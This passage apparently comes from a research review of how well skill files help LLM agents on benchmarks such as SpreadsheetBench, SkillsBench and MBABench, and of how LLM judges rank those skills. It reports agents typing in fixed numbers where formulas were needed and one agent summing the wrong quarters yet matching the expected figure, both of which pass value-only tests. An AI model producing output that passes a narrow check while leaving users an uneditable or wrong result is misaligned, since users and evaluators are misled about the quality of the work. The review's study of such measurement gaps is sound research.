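Letting the judge choose which three skills to test gives more than four fifths of the benefit of testing all ten, with less than a third of the rollouts. At $0.84 per rollout, testing would cost about $1,500 instead of $5,000. But if the judge had GPT-5.4's unguided accuracy of 46.4%, the same method would gain only about 1.9 points, so the team would do better to pick the three at random.

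SkillLift divides the work in a similar way, using scoring that takes little compute between small batches of rollouts. Kang and Wen compared it with two methods that test the agent more often, which used 2.1 to 2.7 times as many tokens to reach a high pass rate. The comparison leaves out tasks on which a method never reached that level. Even with SkillLift, the scheduling skill took 7.4 million tokens, which makes sense for a job an agent will repeat many times but not for a single schedule.

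The calculation assumes that the judge is 65% accurate on skills that weren't written to the rubric. If the extractor uses the validated rubric as a meta-skill, all ten skills will probably explain failures, name tools and forbid risky actions. A judge with the same rubric would then have much less to distinguish them by. At 50% accuracy, its three choices would be no better than random, and the team would need more rollouts to find the best skill. Huang and colleagues could check this by asking their judge to rank the guided skills, which already have measured results.

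## Is benchmark gain the right measure of usefulness?

Every comparison so far ranks skills by how well an agent scores with them. But a judge that prefers the lower-scoring skill may be responding to a real benefit that the benchmark doesn't measure. On SpreadsheetBench, agents score higher when they write fixed values instead of formulas, but an accountant who reopens the file next month will probably want the totals to update when the figures change. For that accountant, the skill with the smaller gain could be better.

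### What a score can miss

Finance experts do object to fixed values. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) had agents build complete financial workbooks, such as a model of a company that an investment fund might buy. Managers use these workbooks to see how the result changes when they change an assumption, such as growth of 5% instead of 3%. Several agents, including the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT, tended to type in numbers where the workbook needed formulas. The numbers were usually correct, but Yen and colleagues call such workbooks "professionally inadequate and difficult to edit".

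In one task, an agent filled more than 1,000 rows of a trading simulation with results it had calculated elsewhere. In another, it added up the wrong set of quarters and happened to get the expected figure anyway. A test that only compares values would pass both. An LLM judge with a detailed rubric and a reference solution caught both errors, and its verdicts matched 92% of 408 expert annotations. (This judge read finished workbooks, which is an easier job than predicting from a skill what an agent will do.)

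*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the successor to SpreadsheetBench, still has this problem. Its 321 tasks are based on real business data, and its workbooks average about 12 sheets. But when agents build or debug a workbook, the score depends on whether the computed values match a reference file, so typed-in numbers could apparently earn full marks. Only the chart tasks use criteria written by experts.

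A company may also install a skill to make agents work in a particular way, so Shaposhnikov and colleagues score the result and the method separately. In one of their tasks, an agent repairs a script that relies on an outdated command-line tool. One rubric covers the result, such as whether the script downloads the right model. The other covers the skill's conventions, such as reading the access token from an environment variable instead of using a login command. Scoring only the result would give the skill no credit for getting the agent to follow these conventions. However, the conventions come from the skill itself, so a high score on the second rubric shows that the agent followed the skill's instructions without showing whether they were worth following.

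### What a measured gain still shows

These examples show that SpreadsheetBench is an incomplete measure of a good spreadsheet, but they are a weak defence of the judge. Huang and colleagues told the judge that the agent had to produce correct values in specified cells and asked which skill would improve the agent's performance more, and the judge answered incorrectly. It gave no reasons, so there is no evidence that its choice took future users of the file into account.

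The skill with the smaller gain didn't ask for live formulas either, since it left that choice to the agent. Flash-Lite's other advantage, the advice to delete rows from the bottom up, would help anyone who wants the right rows deleted. In ALFWorld, an agent's failure to find an object is unlikely to benefit any user.

A gain of 14.7 points is narrow evidence because it concerns one agent, one way of running it and one kind of task, but it does come from an agent using the skill. An opinion about the text becomes evidence only once someone has checked opinions of that kind against something else. Yen and colleagues did this for their judge. Two MBAs and three finance professionals spent more than 700 hours refining the criteria, planting errors in good workbooks and marking agents' work. They replaced a poor measure with a better one, and that seems the right response here too.

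A better measure might reverse some of the rankings. An agent that follows Flash-Lite's advice to write fixed values would probably lose marks on the formula criteria in MBABench. The validated rubric can't detect this, because it only asks whether a skill forbids specific harmful actions. A warning against formulas earns the mark whether or not the user wants formulas. (An agent could satisfy both kinds of user by writing the formulas and having a spreadsheet program recalculate the file before saving it.)

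### The same skill with different agents

Even if everyone agreed on the measure, a skill wouldn't have a single gain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Skill Add Value?*, gave three agents the same spreadsheet skill on 399 SpreadsheetBench tasks:

| Agent's model | No skill | With the skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 15.5% | 19.8% | +4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.5% | 61.4% | +14.9 |
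| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.1% | 73.4% | +27.3 |

DeepSeek and GLM scored equally well without the skill, but GLM gained 12 points more from it. Even if we treat the two scores in each row as independent, the standard error of each gain is at most about 3.5 points, so noise can't explain a range this wide.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with six targets. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a skill from GPT-5.4's logs, and the gains ranged from 1.8 points for Gemini Pro to 9.5 for Qwen-35B. This result is weaker, because if the true gains were equal, a spread that wide would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a second skill from the logs of Qwen-9B, the weakest target, and that skill lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points.

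The logs show a possible reason why a skill can suit one agent and not another. With some skills, Qwen-9B stopped rewriting whole sheets as tables and started editing the workbook in place. Editing in place preserved more of the workbook's structure, but it was more complicated, and the small model made more mistakes. A stronger model might have benefited from the same advice.

The software around the model matters as well, as the reversed order of GPT-5.4's skills in Codex suggested. The full results from Huang and colleagues cover four agents, and the last three columns show the change in score with each extractor's skill:

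| Agent | No skill | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 70.0% | +1.0 | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 66.5% | +4.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.5% | +4.0 | −5.5 | +3.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 42.5% | −1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The average gain is 0.4 points, and four of the twelve changes are losses. Huang and colleagues describe this as consistent with their main results, which overstates the agreement. For the two GPT targets, skills from these three extractors raised scores by an average of 3.9 points in the main experiment but lowered them by an average of 0.2 in Codex. GPT-5.4 also scored higher in Codex with no skill (53.5%) than in the main experiment with its best skill (51.8%). Perhaps Codex already leads the agent to do much of what the skills recommend.

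Cheng and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison. They took the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, with the 232 skills that come with them, and ran three models in three harnesses. Each cell shows the pass rate without and with the skills:

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.2% → 54.0% | 30.7% → 47.9% | 24.1% → 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% → 44.4% | 35.6% → 50.2% | 36.4% → 48.3% |
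| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% → 6.9% | 3.4% → 17.2% | 13.4% → 24.5% |

The skills raised average scores in all nine configurations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. GPT-5.5 gained most in OpenCode but scored highest in Codex, so the set-up with the largest gain is not necessarily the best one.

Individual tasks were less consistent, since 32 of the 87 (36.78%) had both gains and losses. One of these tasks allowed any method for scheduling blocks of exams, but its skills favored integer programming, an exact mathematical technique. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time on all three with them. In one of the timed-out attempts, it left part of the goal out of its equations, fixed that, and then spent its remaining time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed all three attempts with the same skills. In one of them, it switched to a simpler method when its solver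 stopped.

The 36.78% figure probably overstates how often this happens, because Cheng and colleagues ran each condition only three times and counted any difference. If the skills for a task had no effect and every configuration passed it half the time, the chance of at least one gain and one loss among the nine configurations would be about 96%. With a pass rate of 10%, it would still be about 75%. Many tasks are presumably so easy or so hard for most configurations that the results rarely vary, but some of the 32 must be noise. The exam task is more convincing because the logs show how the skills interfered.

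A skill's usefulness can also depend on the skills that come with it. On the 41 tasks with at least three skills, Cheng and colleagues compared giving the agent only the skills with also giving it a plan of which files each step should pass to the next. The plan raised the pass rate by 6.5 to 11.4 points. One task was to copy dates and totals from photographed receipts into a workbook. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed it only with a plan that included saving the text it had read from each receipt, which let it go back and correct mistakes. A judge that scores skills one at a time can't account for how well they work together.

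### Judging a skill for a particular task

If usefulness depends on the task, a judge should do better when shown the task. Cheng and colleagues tested this by reranking five public skills, from a collection of 37,596, for each of the 23 tasks that come with only one skill of their own. Relevance alone had not reliably identified useful skills. Qwen in OpenCode passed 17.4% of attempts with no skill and only 14.5% with the most relevant one.

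Claude Opus 4.6, which had ranked the skills by relevance, scored them again by how much of the work each one supported:

1. Claude breaks the task into separate operations, noting the inputs and constraints of each.
2. It lists the operations that each skill describes, with passages from the skill's files as evidence.
3. For each operation in the task, a skill gets 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for none, and −1 if its procedure breaks a rule of the task.
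4. The skill's score is the average of these marks.

As a formula:

score = (full + 0.5 × partial − conflicting) / number of operations in the task

One of the tasks was to clean up laboratory results recorded in different units. The most relevant skill was a medical unit converter, but reranking put a clinical data cleaner first. The marks below are invented to show how the scoring works:

| Operation | Unit converter | Data cleaner |
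|---|---|---|
| Remove incomplete records | 0 | 1 |
| Put numbers in one format | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spot values in the wrong unit | 0 | 1 |
| Convert those values | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The converter works only if the agent already knows each value's unit, and finding that out is the hard part of the task. The cleaner includes normal clinical ranges, which the agent can use to find values that are probably in the wrong unit. If a skill filled in missing results when the task said to remove those records, it would get −1 for the first operation.

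Reranking improved the first choice in all three configurations:

| Configuration | No skill | Most relevant skill | First after reranking | SkillsBench's own skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 36.2% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek, OpenClaw | 29.0% | 40.6% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen, OpenCode | 17.4% | 14.5% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

Each of these gains amounts to only three or four extra passes. Cheng and colleagues devised the method after seeing how the candidates had done on these tasks, and they acknowledge that it needs testing on other tasks. Still, the same model produced both rankings, so the improvement probably came from asking it a more concrete question and having it read the skills' supporting files.

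*M-SQE* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 411 tasks in several languages. A keyword search found candidate skills, Gemini 3 Flash gave them two kinds of score, and an agent received the top three. The first score rated a skill's general quality, such as correctness and completeness, regardless of the task. The second rated how well the skill fitted the task, including the risk that it would mislead the agent.

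| How the three skills were chosen | General tasks | Tool use | Cultural questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the candidates | 66.2% | 26.1% | 60.0% |
| General quality only | 67.0% | 28.7% | 59.6% |
| Keyword search order | 71.3% | 28.7% | 78.8% |
| Fit to the task only | 71.3% | 38.5% | 88.5% |
| Quality and fit | 74.5% | 39.6% | 90.4% |

Choosing skills by general quality was hardly better than choosing them at random. Much of the benefit of knowing the task came from finding skills on the right topic, which a keyword search can also do. But judging how well a skill fit the task beat the keyword search by about 10 points on tool use and cultural questions, so it captured more than the topic.

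Knowing the task doesn't guarantee good judgment, even when the judge is the model that will use the skill. Xu and colleagues showed each agent a task and a skill and had it choose whether to use the skill. In 14 of 15 combinations of agent and benchmark, the agent accepted the skill on more than 91% of tasks. The exception was on SpreadsheetBench, where DeepSeek accepted the skill on 44.4% of tasks and passed 49.4% of all tasks. It would have passed 61.4% by always using the skill, and about 53% by using it on a random 44.4% of tasks.

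Their alternative is to use past results. To predict a skill's gain on a new task, they average its measured gains on up to six similar tasks, giving more weight to the most similar:

predicted gain = sum of (weight × measured gain)

The predicted gain is 0.3 if the skill turned a failure into a pass on one task (+1, weight 0.5), made no difference on another (0, weight 0.3) and turned a pass into a failure on a third (−1, weight 0.2). The agent uses the skill if the prediction is positive. This rule scored an average of 4.3 points higher than using the skill equally often on randomly chosen tasks. But always using the skill beat the rule in 12 of the 15 combinations. With skills that usually help, the main benefit of selective use was that it saved 3% to 49% of tokens.

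### Does "be specific" carry over?

A rubric built from one set of skills may leave out what matters in another. Cheng and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful skills and made 17 recommendations for skill writers. Some resemble the validated rubric, such as explaining how to diagnose a failure and giving the exact way to run a script. Others are missing from it, such as stating when the skill doesn't apply and which changes require the agent to recheck its result. Cheng and colleagues haven't tested any of the 17 separately.

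Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, provide a more direct test of specificity. Eleven models worked through a series of office, app and data-science tasks, writing skills as they went and retrieving them for later tasks. Some agents wrote one skill for each whole task. Others divided the task into parts and wrote one for each part. These are the average success rates:

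| Agent | No skills | Skills as text | Skills as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| One skill per part of a task | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Skills for whole tasks made agents worse on average, while skills for parts of tasks helped a little. The two kinds of agent also work differently, but when Feng and colleagues gave the whole-task agents the skills for parts of tasks, those agents did better on all three benchmarks than they did with their own skills.

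To explain the difference, they calculated two properties from the text similarity between each skill and the tasks. *Specificity* is the probability that a skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two random tasks are to each other. *Abstractness* measures how evenly the skill's relevance spreads over all N tasks:

abstractness = e^H / N

Here H is the entropy of the similarities after a rescaling that exaggerates their differences, and e^H is roughly the number of tasks to which the skill is relevant. The product of specificity and abstractness is what they call *skill utility*. Three imaginary skills and four tasks show the trade-off, with assumed values for specificity:

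| Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

For the agents that worked in parts, success rose and then fell as either property increased, so neither predicted it alone. The product predicted success much better. When Feng and colleagues sorted tasks into ten groups by the utility of the skills the agent retrieved, the rank correlation between utility and success was 0.95 for these agents and 0.98 for the whole-task agents. Averages over large groups hide most of the variation between tasks, so utility would predict the result of a single task far less well. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they split a collection of skills at its median utility and reran the agents with each half. The agents did better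 with the high-utility half.

The two studies use "specific" differently, so this finding may not contradict the validated rubric. Feng and colleagues call a skill specific when it closely resembles a particular task, while Huang and colleagues call it specific when its steps name the objects and tools involved. Flash-Lite's advice to find cells by their column headers is specific in Huang and colleagues' sense, but it applies to almost any spreadsheet.

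The whole-task skills had plenty of the second kind of detail. Feng and colleagues told the models to include exact command names and any surprising behavior, such as a parameter with an unexpected name. One skill lists every command for ordering selected items from an Amazon shopping cart. Such detail wasn't enough to make the skills useful on other tasks, so a judge with the validated rubric might well give high marks to skills that lower an agent's score. Huang and colleagues were unlikely to discover this problem because every skill they compared was meant to cover a whole domain.
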